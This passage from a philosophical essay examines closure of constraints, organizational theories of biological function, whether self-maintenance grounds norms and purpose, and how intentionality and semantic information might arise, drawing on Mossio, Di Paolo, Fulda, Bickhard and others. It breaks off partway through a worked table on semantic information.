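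The result changes if the machine helps to maintain the factory. Suppose a lathe turns spindles for a milling machine, and the milling machine cuts gears for the lathe. The shape of each part depends directly on the machine that cut it, even if a mechanic fits the part later. The pair seems to satisfy the definition, with the mechanic as an outside constraint like the rock. This is awkward for Mossio and Bich, who consider closure outside biology highly unlikely and expect any system that achieves it to be biological or on the edge of biology.

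They could require the closed system to maintain every feature its members need. The lathe and the milling machine would then fail, since neither casts its own frame. But a bacterium might fail too, because some of its enzymes need metal atoms that no cell can make. They could also point out that a lathe would last for decades in a dry storeroom, whereas enzymes decay even when idle. Montévil and Mossio remark that a computer's components don't disintegrate when someone takes the machine apart. Still, their formal definition requires only that the constraints produce one another and doesn't specify how quickly they would otherwise decay.

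A factory that made, fitted and replaced all its own parts would be a much stronger case than two machine tools, and the definition would not exclude it for being made of steel.

### What a part is for

Mossio and colleagues use closure to explain function. For them, a trait has a function in a self-maintaining system if it meets three conditions:

1. The trait contributes to maintaining the system's organization.
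2. That organization helps to produce and maintain the trait.
3. The system is differentiated, meaning that it produces distinct structures that contribute to its maintenance in different ways.

Pumping blood is the heart's function because it helps keep the body alive, and the body in turn maintains the heart along with many other organs that do different things. A flame fails the third condition. It does several things to keep itself alight, but Mossio and colleagues hold that a single pattern does them all, so it makes no sense to ask what each part is for. Montévil and Mossio later put the idea more simply by saying that constraints subject to closure are functions.

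The three conditions also separate functions from things that resemble them. Oxygen helps maintain an animal, but the animal doesn't make it, so oxygen is useful without having a function. A diseased heart that no longer pumps meets the second and third conditions but fails the first, so it is dysfunctional. A function doesn't have to be indispensable. People can live without sight, but they have to find other ways of moving around and getting food, which Mossio and colleagues describe as a different regime of self-maintenance.

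Mossio and colleagues allow that even the heart's noise might acquire a secondary function when doctors use it for diagnosis, because the diagnosis can help keep the patient, and therefore the heart, alive. They also think a nose may have the secondary function of supporting glasses. Its primary function is still to warm and humidify air, because this contribution belongs to a more basic regime of self-maintenance.

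In *Against Organizational Functions* (2017), Justin Garson argues that the organizational approach is too liberal in assigning functions, and that three attempts to avoid this problem fail. Rider describes two of his examples. A gas leak in a laboratory might persist because it knocks out any scientist who comes to seal it, but it doesn't have the function of preserving itself. A panic disorder can also entrench itself without having a function.

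The full definitions seem to handle both cases. The escaping gas prevents a repair but doesn't produce the hole, and the leak isn't differentiated. The panic disorder belongs to a differentiated organism, but it maintains itself, not the person's organization. Garson's objection works better against the simpler claim that a trait has a function whenever it contributes to its own persistence.

### Functions from history

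The main rival is the natural-selection analysis, on which a trait's function is the effect that selection favoured it for. Philosophers call this kind of account etiological because it defines function by a trait's causal history. It excludes flames, since they have no history of selection. It also explains malfunction, because a heart that can't pump fails to do what selection favoured hearts for.

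The two accounts will often agree, because the most basic contribution of a trait is likely to be an old one that selection has favoured. But they disagree about a trait that has stopped doing what selection favoured it for. The usual etiological account says it still has its function, whereas Mossio and colleagues say it only used to have one. (An etiologist could narrow this gap by counting only recent selection.)

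The organizational and etiological accounts also disagree about traits that help an organism now but have no history of selection. If chemists assembled a working cell from scratch, its membrane would have a function immediately on the organizational account. On the etiological account, it would have none until selection had acted on the cell's descendants. Someone assessing a new artificial system would therefore need to know how it works now on the organizational account, but its history on the etiological one.

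Mossio and colleagues mainly object that etiological functions are epiphenomenal, meaning that attributing one to a trait tells us nothing about what the trait does for the system now. Defenders of the etiological account are aware of this implication, but reply that present usefulness can't distinguish a function from a lucky benefit, and that only selection can supply the right standard.

Reproduction is a problem for the organizational account, because a stallion's sperm do nothing to keep the stallion alive. Mossio and colleagues concede that such traits have no function in the individual. They suggest that reproductive traits have functions in larger self-maintaining systems, which individuals belong to and which last for generations, but they admit that nobody has yet worked out a theory of these systems. Saborido, Mossio and Moreno (2011) took up the problem at length in *Biological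 Organization and Cross-Generation Functions*.

Critics have argued that this solution turns the organizational account into an etiological one. If the system spans generations, the stallion's sperm are explained by what his ancestors' sperm did. He has them whether or not he ever breeds, so attributing a function to them doesn't describe what they are doing now, which was the complaint against the etiological account. The critics think their conclusion extends beyond reproduction. One could argue that even a heart's current beats can't explain why it exists now, because only earlier beats could have helped to produce it.

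An organizational theorist can accept part of this. Mossio and colleagues had already written that their account mirrors the etiological strategy, since it explains why a trait exists by its effects. But their explanation depends on an organization maintaining itself, not on selection. A lineage of identical organisms could maintain itself without selection, which requires variants that do better or worse than one another. The relevant history of a heart may also be no longer than the animal's life, and the heart must still contribute to the animal's maintenance now.

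This seems a good answer for hearts. It is weaker for a stallion that never breeds, because his sperm don't contribute to his own organization or to that of his lineage. The account then has to rely on what sperm do in other horses.

### Finding closure in a real system

To look for closure, an assessor would choose a process and measure its pace. They would remove or alter a suspected constraint to see whether the result changes, and check that the constraint is the same before and after the process. They would then look for whatever produces or repairs that constraint, test whether the dependence is direct, and repeat this for each new constraint. The system is closed if the chain of dependences eventually leads back to its starting point as the definition requires.

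This would be a lot of work even for a bacterium, which contains thousands of kinds of protein. A diagram with only 1,000 constraints has 999,000 possible arrows. The results can also be misleading. If an assessor removes one enzyme and another catalyzes its reaction instead, a real dependence may not show up. If the cell dies, nearly every process stops, so it is hard to tell which ones depended directly on the enzyme.

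As with autopoiesis, closure has to be identified over time, because the constraints operate at different times. In an adult mammal, their timescales range from a fraction of a second for fast neural events to much of a lifespan for the upkeep of bone. Whether something counts as a constraint also depends on the level of description. Removing one cell from a blood vessel makes almost no difference to the flow, so a single cell usually isn't a constraint at the level of the whole animal, although the tissue it belongs to is.

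Montévil and Mossio accept that every actual description of closure is partial and call a complete one a "theoretical horizon". They recommend attributing closure only to the largest set of mutually dependent constraints in the available description. The heart and lungs depend on each other, for example, but only the whole set of organs that makes up the organism counts as closed. The boundary of a closed system may therefore move when biologists discover another dependence.

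The rule about the largest set makes symbiosis difficult to handle. If two cells depend directly on each other, the closed system is the pair, and neither cell seems to be closed by itself. Montévil and Mossio therefore propose a graded measure, the tendency to closure. An assessor starts with a small volume V inside one cell and counts the dependencies within it, K(V). As the volume expands, the count rises quickly until the volume includes the whole cell, then levels off until the volume reaches the next cell. The sharp drop in the rate of increase marks the first cell's boundary. So far they have applied the measure only to a toy example, and the assessor needs some idea of where the cells are before choosing a starting volume.

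Rider thinks incompleteness is not a defect if closure is understood as a general model that researchers adapt to particular cases by adding detail. He describes work by Montévil and the cancer researcher Ana Soto on mammary cells in a three-dimensional culture. Their model has five interacting layers of constraints, including mechanical forces and nutrition, and experimenters can vary these constraints to isolate what each contributes. Rider would judge the theory by how well it guides such research, not by whether it handles all of Garson's counterexamples.

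That is a reasonable standard for biologists designing an experiment, but it is less helpful for deciding whether a particular system is closed. An assessor can show that a system contains closure by thoroughly testing a single ring of constraints, even without the rest of the diagram, but must trace every constraint to show that it contains none. Such tracing is often easier for a machine than for a cell, because the manufacturer has the drawings and parts list and can usually say which supplier made each part.

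## Purpose and norms from self-maintenance

On the organizational account of function, pumping is a heart's function because it helps keep the animal alive. This assumes that staying alive counts as success for the animal. A storm also lasts only as long as its winds keep feeding it, but nobody thinks a storm has failed when it ends. Defenders of the account therefore need a reason to treat an organism's continued existence as a standard, and as the organism's own standard rather than one that biologists apply to it.

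Most of them rely on some version of this argument:

1. A living system is precarious, which means that its parts and processes would run down without the activity of the whole.
2. It therefore has to keep acting in order to go on existing.
3. Some conditions help it to do so, and others threaten it.
4. Those conditions are therefore good or bad for the system, and there are things it ought to do by its own standard.

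Biologists can check the first three steps by experiment. If a bacterium's chemistry stops, its enzymes decay and its membrane leaks. Sugar keeps the bacterium going, and strong acid destroys it. The words "good", "bad" and "ought" appear only in the last step, and most of the dispute is about whether the earlier steps justify them.

Unlike a granite boulder, which persists without any activity, an organism is precarious. How precarious it is can vary over its life. A bacterial spore, for example, can survive for years with almost no activity, so the argument applies best to organisms in their active state.

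### Kant, Jonas and Varela's change of mind

In the *Critique of Judgment* (1790), Immanuel Kant called organisms natural purposes. In a tree, the branches grow leaves and the leaves feed the branches, so each part is both a means and an end for the rest. The parts of a watch also serve one another, but no part makes another. García-Valdecasas (2021), in *On the naturalisation of teleology*, explains that Kant modelled explanation on Newton's mechanics, which did not explain how parts could produce one another. Kant concluded that we have to treat organisms as if they had purposes, without being able to say why.

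The philosopher Hans Jonas thought organisms really have purposes. In *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), he argued that unlike a stone, which keeps its matter, an organism can only stay the same by replacing its matter. It doesn't depend on any particular matter, but it always needs more, and this need gives it a stake in what happens to it.

Jonas also thought that we recognise purpose in other organisms because we are alive ourselves. Villalobos and Ward (2015), in *Living Systems*, describe how this attitude passed to enactivism, the school of cognitive science that grounds mind in the self-maintaining activity of living bodies. Enactivists reason that because we experience ourselves as having goals and values, we should not assume that other living things lack them. This argument is weak on its own. We share being alive with bacteria, but we also share having mass with stones, so Jonas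 needs a reason to think that life is the property that matters, which he tries to give in his account of metabolism.

Maturana and Varela originally rejected all this. In *Dispensability of Teleonomy*, a chapter of their 1980 book, they argued that understanding how living things are organized does not require the notion of purpose. They also dismissed teleonomy, biologists' term for the appearance of purpose without any commitment to real purposes. In passages García-Valdecasas quotes, they call living systems "purposeless" and hold that purposes "belong to the domain of descriptions". On their view, an observer who sees a bacterium swimming towards sugar can predict what will probably happen next, and so may say that it is looking for food. Inside the bacterium, however, there are only reactions that follow one another.

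Varela later changed his mind. In *Life after Kant*, published after his death, Weber and Varela (2002) proposed revising the view, customary since Kant, that observers add purposiveness to organisms. They held that an organism's purposes are "truly biological features", inseparable from the process by which it establishes its identity. Autopoiesis seemed to provide a natural account of how parts make one another, which Kant had lacked. According to García-Valdecasas, they even claimed that our concept of causality derives from the purposiveness of living things. The argument from self-maintenance does not depend on that claim.

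Varela's two positions may be closer than they look. As García-Valdecasas points out, Varela and Maturana had always said that an autopoietic system subordinates every change to maintaining its organization, and many theorists would now count such resistance to disturbance as a mark of purpose.

### Di Paolo's correction

The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo welcomed Varela's turn but thought autopoiesis alone couldn't support it. A thriving bacterium and one that will starve to death in a few minutes are both still producing themselves, so by the standard of autopoiesis they are doing equally well. Autopoiesis yields only one norm, which a system meets until it dies. It doesn't distinguish better from worse among living systems or explain how an organism could respond to a danger before the danger kills it.

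Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, therefore added a further requirement, adaptivity. His definition uses the notion of viability, the range of conditions within which a system can go on existing. An adaptive system can, in some circumstances, regulate its own states and its relation to its environment. When those states are close enough to the limit of viability, the regulation has the following results:

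1. The system distinguishes tendencies that will bring its states towards the limit from tendencies that will take them away from it, and acts accordingly.
2. As a consequence, it turns tendencies of the dangerous kind into safe ones, or at least brings them closer to being safe, so that its future states don't reach the limit while still heading outward.

For example, imagine two cells that each have an energy reserve of 60 units and die if it falls to 20. Food is scarce, and both lose 5 units a minute.

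| Minute | Reserve of the unregulated cell | Reserve of the adaptive cell |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 50 | 50 |
| 4 | 40 | 40 |
| 6 | 30 | 36 |
| 8 | 20 (dies) | 42 |
| 10 | – | 48 |

After four minutes, both cells have 40 units and, at the current rate, will reach the limit in another (40 − 20) ÷ 5 = 4 minutes. The unregulated cell carries on as before and dies four minutes later. The adaptive cell detects the decline, stops growing and starts to search for food. Its loss drops to 2 units a minute, which is still a dangerous tendency but closer to a safe one. Two minutes later it finds sugar and begins to gain 3 units a minute, so the tendency is now safe.

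The cell has to respond to both the size of its reserve and how that size is changing. A reserve of 40 calls for action if it is falling fast, but not if it is rising. A reaction whose speed depends on how fast the reserve is falling would be enough to detect the difference, so the cell doesn't need a mind.

Di Paolo's definition allows for failures short of death. The adaptive cell might have responded too late, or swum the wrong way and recovered by luck. The definition also shows why an assessor can't rely on a record of the reserve, since a cell with no regulation could have drifted into the sugar at the right moment and produced the same record. To tell the two apart, the assessor would have to change the food supply and see whether the cell's activity changes in response.

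Adaptivity still gives organisms a rather narrow set of norms. Barrett objects that enactivists' explicit definitions make norms purely negative, so they only rule things out. In the example, the cell ought to avoid falling to 20. Once it is safely above the limit, the definition doesn't make 80 better than 48 or give the cell anything to aim for.

### Whose norm is it?

A thermostat also detects and counters departures from a set value, but its owner chose that value and is the one who gets cold if it fails. Fulda, in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, calls the goals of thermostats and guided missiles derivative because people determine them by design. The argument from self-maintenance gives a more specific reason for the same conclusion. A thermostat set to 20° would last just as long in a room at 5°, so its existence does not depend on the temperature it controls.

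Now suppose the thermostat's own survival depends on the temperature, because it hangs in an Arctic hut and its circuits will crack at −40°. By running the heater, it protects itself as well as the people in the hut. It still isn't precarious, because it would last for decades in a warm drawer without doing anything. The cold threatens it from outside, whereas an active bacterium would run down even in ideal surroundings if its own processes stopped.

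A robot vacuum that returns to its dock when its battery is low looks more like an organism. The energy reserves in the table could almost be readings from its battery. A good robot turns back sooner if its charge is falling fast, so it has something like the regulation that Di Paolo describes. But a cell that reaches its limit falls apart, while a robot with a flat battery stops working and stays intact until its owner carries it to the dock. The robot needs to stay charged so that it can clean the floor, which is its owner's goal.

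Whether a norm is a system's own depends on whether the system's regulation protects its own continued existence. The robot's norm doesn't belong to someone else merely because a programmer chose the charge at which the robot turns back. A bacterium didn't choose its thresholds either, since natural selection shaped them. A cell that chemists assembled from scratch would be just as precarious as a bacterium, so by this argument it would have norms of its own too.

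A small change to the robot makes this harder to apply. Suppose the robot stores everything it has learned about the house in memory that is erased when the power fails. A flat battery then destroys the learned program that guides the robot. That program also keeps itself in existence by guiding the robot to the dock. The program, if not the robot, now seems both precarious and adaptive.

A defender of the argument could reply that the program doesn't make or repair the chips it runs on, but this reply relies on self-production, which is not in any of the four steps. Without the further premise that the system produces its own parts, the argument implies that some fairly simple machines have norms. Weber, Varela and Di Paolo would presumably add the premise, since they all start from autopoiesis.

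### Can a fact about survival yield a norm?

Many philosophers, following David Hume, hold that no statement about what ought to happen follows from statements about what does happen. The argument from self-maintenance seems to break this rule. In Fulda's reconstruction, organizational theorists such as Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio reason that a system ought to cause certain effects because those effects must occur if the system is to exist. But "must" here only expresses a causal condition. A fire must also have oxygen to exist, but this doesn't imply that it ought to get oxygen.

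Organizational theorists can reply that by "ought" they mean only that a process can succeed or fail, not that it has a moral obligation. They still have to explain why survival is the standard, given that every organism also dies. Their best answer is that survival is special among the effects of an organism's activity because it explains why the activity is still going on. Mossio and his colleague Leonardo Bich express this idea as "biological systems are what they do", a slogan that García-Valdecasas quotes.

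García-Valdecasas doesn't think this is enough. He distinguishes conditional explanations, in which one thing is necessary for another, from teleological ones, in which a thing exists for the sake of some good. Hearts are necessary for circulating oxygen, but also for heart attacks. He argues that we need to identify a beneficiary to say which of these a heart is for.

Mutual production doesn't guarantee that there is something that can benefit. Suppose that molecule A catalyses the production of B, B that of C, and C that of A. The cycle keeps going, but the new molecules are separate from the old ones, and "the set" is only a label for all of them together. García-Valdecasas sees nothing in this cycle that could benefit.

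He prefers the anthropologist Terrence Deacon's theory of teleodynamics. Deacon starts from the fact that self-organizing processes such as whirlpools use up the differences in energy or material that drive them, so they eventually stop if left alone. Deacon thinks purpose arises when two such processes limit each other. In his hypothetical example, the autogen, a set of molecules catalyse one another's production and release a by-product that assembles into a shell, like that of a virus. The shell tends to form where the reactions are fastest, so it encloses the catalysts and stops them from using up all their raw material. If the shell later breaks where more raw material is available, the reactions start again and build a new one.

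The autogen is a useful example because it resists its own breakdown and is much simpler than a cell. García-Valdecasas takes the beneficiary to be the individual whose integrity the autogen preserves. A sceptic can accept the chemistry and still ask why staying intact benefits a shell full of molecules. Deacon's autogen is a better candidate for having norms than a whirlpool, but Deacon, like organizational theorists, still has to get from causes to norms.

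Self-maintenance provides a standard that no observer invented. That the organism is answerable to this standard is a further claim, and someone who doubts it can describe the same organism in purely causal terms without leaving out any causes.

### Acting against survival

Organisms often do things that shorten their lives. A honeybee usually dies after stinging a person, a Pacific salmon dies after spawning, and people sometimes go on hunger strike. Some self-destructive behaviour is compatible with the argument, because a standard must be possible to violate. A moth that flies into a flame, for example, has failed. But the bee and the hunger striker don't seem to have made a mistake.

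One reply is to enlarge the system. The bee's sting may help to maintain the colony, much as organizational theorists explain the function of a stallion's sperm by appealing to a system that spans generations. But the norm then belongs to the colony, which is a problem if the aim was to find out what the bee ought to do.

Enactivists can also say that an animal has more than one self to maintain. The philosopher Evan Thompson describes a bodily self produced by metabolism and a "sensorimotor self" arising from loops of perception and action. One could extend this idea to a person's habits and commitments, which may conflict with her body's needs. But if every self-sustaining pattern has its own norms, then so does a panic disorder, since it also sustains itself.

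A more modest position is that self-maintenance explains how norms arose at all but does not determine what each one requires. This seems more plausible, but it makes the argument less useful to an assessor, who could no longer infer a system's norms from the limits of its viability.

Fulda raises a milder version of the problem. An animal that tries and fails to catch an insect or cool itself slightly won't die. He concludes that organizational theorists make norms all-or-nothing by identifying goals with effects that maintain the system. Adaptivity partly answers this objection, since a missed insect leaves the animal's energy reserve a little closer to the limit. But it doesn't help with a well-fed cat that pounces on a toy mouse and misses, because the cat has failed at something without getting any closer to starving.

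### The case for going back to Maturana

Villalobos and Ward argue that the features of living systems Thompson cites don't justify talk of purpose, and that Maturana's view is preferable on this point. They don't try to settle whether Maturana's view of life is right.

Thompson contrasts organisms, which determine their own behaviour, with cash machines, which people control from outside. For Maturana, however, every physical system determines its own changes. Pressing a button on a tape recorder only triggers the music, and the recorder's structure determines what happens next. If this is what self-determination means, organisms and machines both have it.

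Thompson also relies on organizational closure, in which an animal's sensing and movement depend on each other. Villalobos and Ward reply that a closed loop, like a circle, doesn't point anywhere. The part of the loop that runs through the environment is a link like any other. An observer in the environment naturally sees the animal as directed towards the environment, just as whether a car is approaching or moving away depends on where one is standing.

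Organisms respond to only some features of their surroundings, but that doesn't explain purpose either. A candle flame needs oxygen and not argon, yet it doesn't value oxygen. The water in a cup of tea takes up material from the leaves but not from the bag. Thompson could say that purpose requires both closure and selective response, but Villalobos and Ward think he would then have to explain why two features that don't produce purpose separately should produce it together.

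Their argument about the circle works well against closure in sensing and moving. It works less well against self-production, because a cell that makes its own membrane has a boundary that doesn't depend on where an observer stands. They also set adaptivity aside and allow that enactivists might justify talk of purpose on other grounds.

Adaptivity does provide a direction. The cell in the example has a limit at 20 units, and its regulation moves it away from that limit regardless of where the observer is. Adaptivity also distinguishes the cell from the flame, which is as precarious as any organism but doesn't detect that its wax is running out. The recharging robot, by contrast, regulates its charge but wouldn't fall apart if the charge ran out.

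An enactivist might therefore require both precariousness and adaptivity, and would again have to explain why the combination matters. A fairly good answer is that in an organism, the regulating mechanism is among the things that will be lost if regulation fails. Neither the flame nor the ordinary robot has such a mechanism.

Maturana could accept that this is a real difference and still deny that it involves purpose. The cell's regulating mechanism is also a structure whose changes are determined by its chemistry. We can say that cells with such mechanisms last longer without mentioning what a cell ought to do. To answer him, one would have to show that leaving out purposes leaves something unexplained.

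### Fulda's two tests for a natural account

Fulda sets two requirements for any attempt to naturalize agency. The first, causal location, is to describe the physical conditions that make something an agent without using the notions of agency or purpose. The second, explanatory indispensability, is to show that goals explain something that causes alone don't.

He uses a cheetah chasing a gazelle to illustrate what goals explain. If the gazelle had jumped the other way, the cheetah would have turned that way too. A full account of the cheetah's nerves and muscles explains how it made the turn it did, while its goal explains why it would have done something different, through different causes, if catching the gazelle had required it. Goals also set a standard, since a turn can be right or wrong for catching the gazelle.

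Fulda calls accounts based on closure and self-maintenance constitutive. He thinks they achieve causal location, because they describe a physical organization and how it differs from a flame's. But he thinks they fail on indispensability, because they treat a goal as one more effect that helps cause the system's persistence. On his view, they explain what keeps a cheetah alive but not what it would have done if the gazelle it was chasing had jumped the other way.

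On the dynamical accounts that Fulda associates with the philosopher Denis Walsh, purpose is a pattern in a system's behavior. A goal is a state that the system tends to reach persistently, despite disturbances, and flexibly, by changing its route when necessary. The system draws on a repertoire of possible responses, and features of its surroundings are affordances if they help or hinder it in reaching the goal. A bacterium's repertoire includes swimming straight and tumbling, and sugar is an affordance because it provides nourishment. These concepts give goals an explanatory role, but they are defined in terms of one another and place no requirements on a system's internal structure. As a result, the accounts draw no sharp line between agents and other things.

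Fulda doesn't regard the missing line as a defect. He compares agency to viscosity, which honey, water and milk all have even though they are made of different molecules. Physicists identify viscosity by how a fluid flows, and then investigate what makes it flow that way. Gold, by contrast, is defined by its atomic number. Fulda thinks constitutive theorists treat agency like gold when they should treat it like viscosity. He would first identify agents by their pattern of behaviour and then use closure of constraints to explain how organisms produce that pattern, without making closure part of the definition of agency.

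The choice makes a large difference for artefacts. On a constitutive account, the thermostat and the ordinary recharging robot have only derivative goals, however well they perform, and a machine could acquire goals of its own only by maintaining itself in the relevant way. On a dynamical account, an assessor would look at performance. A thermostat does poorly because it can only switch a heater on and off. The robot does better because it searches for its dock if someone moves it and goes round a chair that blocks its path. A guided missile that follows a dodging target behaves much like the cheetah.

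Fulda still says that the missile's goals are derivative and the cheetah's intrinsic. It isn't clear that the pattern alone supports this distinction, since a fluid's viscosity is no less real if the fluid was made in a factory. He could point to the missile's narrower repertoire, but that is a difference of degree, and engineers can widen a repertoire. He could appeal to the cheetah's self-maintenance, which would separate the two cases cleanly. But self-maintenance would then help decide what counts as an agent, and on his own view it should only explain how agents work.

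## Intentionality: when a state means something to the system itself

A cheetah chasing a gazelle needs an internal state directed at the gazelle. A guided missile also has internal states that track its target, and its engineers can say what each one stands for. But those states, like the marks on a map, may have meaning only because someone interprets them. A theory of intentionality has to explain how a state could mean something to the system that has it.

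### Borrowed meaning

In *The Interactivist Model* (2008), Bickhard argues that codes can't be the basic form of representation. In Morse code, three dots stand for the letter s, but only for people who already know the dots, the letter and the rule that links them. The code changes the form of a message, but the content comes from representations those people already have.

Natural correlations have the same problem. Physicists count neutrinos in a mine to learn about fusion in the sun. The count depends on the fusion by physical law, but physicists can learn about the sun from it only if they already know how the two are related. Activity in the optic nerve likewise depends on what is in front of the eye, but nothing in the activity shows what it depends on.

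There are also too many correlations to choose from. When someone looks at a table, her brain activity correlates with the table, but also with the pattern of light on her retina and, more remotely, with the supernova that made some of the table's atoms. A theory has to explain which of these the activity is about. It can't rely on an interpreter in her head to pick the right one, because the interpreter's own states would need meaning too.

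Collier (1999), in *Autonomy in Anticipatory Systems*, calls intentionality derivative if it depends on an outside system that has intentionality of its own. He thought this was true of all the artificial control systems of his time, and also of organs and parts of cells. An eye, for example, gets any intentionality it has from the animal it belongs to. On his view, then, being made of living material is not enough for intrinsic meaning.

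### Sense-making

Enactivists think meaning begins with what they call sense-making. Sugar has the same chemical structure whether or not any organism is nearby, but it is food only for an organism that can digest it. By keeping itself alive, an organism makes some features of its surroundings matter to it and others not.

A bacterium such as *E. coli* finds sugar by comparing the current concentration with that of a few seconds ago. If the concentration is rising, the bacterium tends to keep swimming. If it is falling, the bacterium soon tumbles and sets off in a new, random direction. Over many runs it drifts towards the sugar. Enactivists hold that the rise means something to the bacterium, whether or not an observer interprets it, because responding to the rise helps the bacterium maintain itself.

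This answer depends on the claim that self-maintenance gives the bacterium norms, so anyone who rejects that claim will reject sense-making too. It also doesn't explain how an organism detects what matters. Segundo-Ortin (2020), in *Agency From a Radical Embodied Standpoint*, finds this gap in enactivist accounts of agency, which avoid inner representations. He proposes filling it with ecological psychology, the school founded by James Gibson, which holds that animals pick up information about their surroundings directly. For example, when an animal moves its head, nearby objects seem to move faster than distant ones, so the animal can perceive depth without making inferences.

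Segundo-Ortin's proposal explains how an animal could get information about depth. But the link between apparent speed and distance is a lawful correlation, like the one between neutrinos and fusion, so the information's meaning for the animal would still have to come from how the animal uses it.

### Why self-production gives only reactions

Arnellos and colleagues think that autopoietic closure gives a system only part of what it needs for meaning. Closure holds the system together and gives it the basic purpose of keeping itself going. But the system can register only those aspects of its surroundings that its existing processes can deal with, and closure alone doesn't enable it to develop a new response when something unforeseen happens. They call this reactive agency and distinguish it from active agency, which requires a system to form new functions directed at new goals.

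Suppose a cell has a fixed response to sugar and none to a toxin that has just entered its pond. Its chemistry may be fully closed, but it will treat the poisoned water like ordinary water until it dies. In *What is Autonomy?*, Collier (2002) makes the related complaint that autopoiesis made autonomous systems "dynamically closed to information".

Arnellos and colleagues also point out that rocks and crystals hold together well without being agents. This argument is weaker, since rocks don't produce their own parts. It shows that cohesion is not enough for agency, which few defenders of autopoiesis would deny.

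Arnellos and colleagues therefore add a second kind of closure, interaction closure, which they take from Collier. A system has it if the results of its interactions with its surroundings help maintain the processes that produce those interactions. For example, a bacterium swims to sugar, which powers its swimming. Interactions can now count as successes or failures. But a bacterium with two fixed responses could have this kind of closure too, so they turn to Bickhard to explain how a system chooses what to do when it can't be sure of the outcome.

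### Bickhard's account of representation

Bickhard starts by contrasting a candle flame, which can only burn, with a bacterium, which selects between swimming and tumbling as conditions change. He calls a system like the bacterium recursively self-maintenant, because it maintains its ability to maintain itself.

As Arnellos and colleagues present the model, representation arises from such choices in four steps:

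1. **Differentiation.** The system's interaction with its surroundings leaves it in one internal state or another. The bacterium is in one state if the concentration is rising and in another if it is falling. These states distinguish two kinds of surroundings but don't describe either.
2. **Indication.** Each state indicates which further interactions are possible. A rising concentration indicates that the bacterium can usefully keep swimming.
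3. **Presupposition.** The indicated interaction will succeed only under certain conditions. For example, the chemical must be one that the bacterium can digest. These conditions are the content of the representation, although nothing inside the bacterium spells them out.
4. **Error.** The conditions may not hold. If the interaction then fails to produce the internal result that the system anticipated, the system can detect the failure.

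Suppose a chemist adds a sweetener to the dish that triggers the bacterium's sugar receptors but provides no energy. The bacterium swims towards it, which presupposes that the sweetener will provide energy, and that is false. This is an error whether or not an observer assigns a meaning to the receptors.

A bacterium with only sugar receptors can't detect the error, so it will keep swimming towards the sweetener until it starves. A bacterium that also registers its own energy level could stop responding to its sugar receptors and search at random when swimming towards the sweetener doesn't raise that level. It would have detected that swimming failed, though not why.

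Bickhard argues that any theory of representation must allow for errors that the system itself can detect. He takes seriously an old sceptical argument that nobody can check their own representations, because they would have to step outside themselves to compare them with the world. If this were right, he says, no organism could learn from its mistakes or use them to guide its behaviour. The second bacterium avoids the problem by comparing an anticipated change in its energy with the actual change, both of which are internal. It doesn't have to detect errors reliably, since Bickhard requires only that a system be able to detect some of them.

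An assessor could test this by making a system's usual action fail while its sensors keep reporting what they normally report. If the system then changes what it does, the failure itself must have affected it.

The ordinary sugar-seeking bacterium is a borderline case. Arnellos and colleagues say a system needs representations when it must learn, when the outcome of an interaction is uncertain, or when it must choose between actions by their expected results. A system doesn't need them when a stimulus triggers a fixed response.

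### Testing Collier's chain

Collier summarizes his argument as "No meaning without intention; no intention without function; no function without autonomy", where "intention" means intentionality. The argument rules out meaning in a machine that lacks autonomy only if all three claims are true.

Viruses are a hard case for the link between function and autonomy. Biologists say that the function of a virus's protein coat is to protect its genes, but the virus doesn't maintain itself. The infected cell makes all of the virus's parts. Collier could say that the coat's function is derivative, like an organ's, but the coat doesn't serve the cell, which the virus often destroys. Defining function by natural selection avoids this problem, because selection favoured coats that protected the genes inside. The link between function and autonomy is therefore convincing mainly to people who already accept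 an organizational account of function.

The link also depends on how much autonomy a function requires. For Bickhard, anything that helps keep a flame alight serves a function for the flame. He avoids a conflict with Collier by placing flames near the bottom of a scale of autonomy, but if that little autonomy is enough, the link excludes very few systems.

There is a better case that intentionality requires function. A state that is about something can be wrong about it, so there must be a standard for getting it right. Tree rings correlate with a tree's age, but if the tree fails to grow a ring in a dry year, only the person counting the rings can be mistaken about its age. A function provides the missing standard, because something with a function can fail to perform it.

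Jerry Fodor tried to explain error without appealing to function. On a dark night, a horse may cause someone to think "cow". Fodor held that the thought is still about cows, because horses wouldn't cause it unless cows did, whereas cows could cause it even if horses never did. Bickhard's counterexample is a poison that mimics a neurotransmitter, a chemical that carries signals between nerve cells. The poison can occupy a receptor only because the neurotransmitter can, and not the reverse, yet the receptor isn't having a false thought about the poison. This is a good objection to Fodor's proposal, but it doesn't prove that every account of error needs functions.

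Whether meaning requires intentionality depends on how "meaning" is defined. If meaning is whatever matters to a system, it doesn't require intentionality. For example, vitamin C mattered to sailors who had never heard of it and couldn't detect it. If meaning is content that guides a system's choices, it requires intentionality almost by definition. Arnellos and colleagues use the word in this second sense. They also say that a system can act intentionally if meaning mediates its actions, which makes intentionality depend on meaning as well.

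The claim that a system needs meaning to maintain its autonomy seems true only in some surroundings. In a broth with sugar spread evenly throughout, a bacterium can thrive without steering. It needs to respond to differences in its surroundings only when they affect its survival.

### How many bits does survival need?

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, define a measure of this dependence. They start with mutual information, which is how much knowing the state of one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It is measured in bits, and one bit settles a question with two equally likely answers. Mutual information counts every correlation, whether or not it matters to anyone. Kolchinsky and Wolpert define semantic information as the part that a system needs to keep existing.

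An assessor begins by choosing a system, an environment, a period of time and a way of measuring the system's viability. They then scramble the correlations between system and environment while leaving everything else alone, and see how viable the system is at the end of the period. The value of the information is the loss of viability that results:

ΔV = V(actual) − V(scrambled)

Kolchinsky and Wolpert compare rocks, hurricanes and birds. If we swapped rocks between fields, they would last about as long as before. If we moved hurricanes to other patches of warm sea under cool air, an hour later they would be in about the same condition as if we had left them alone. But if birds had hidden food and we moved them to other forests, more of them would die within a year, because they would no longer know where to find food. Information about their surroundings has a high value for the birds and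 very little for rocks and hurricanes.

To find out which information matters, the assessor scrambles only part of it by making some states of the environment indistinguishable to the system. The amount of semantic information is the smallest amount of information that preserves the system's full viability.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a dish has food at one of four places, A, B, C or D, with equal probability. A cell starts with an internal state that matches the food's location, and it swims to the place that state indicates. C and D are so close together that a cell heading for either will also find food at the other. The cell has a 90% chance of surviving the next hour if it finds the food and a 10% chance if it doesn't. We can measure viability by the cell's overall chance of survival.

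| What the cell's state still distinguishes | Information left | Chance of finding food | Chance of surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C and D | 2 bits | 100% | 90% |
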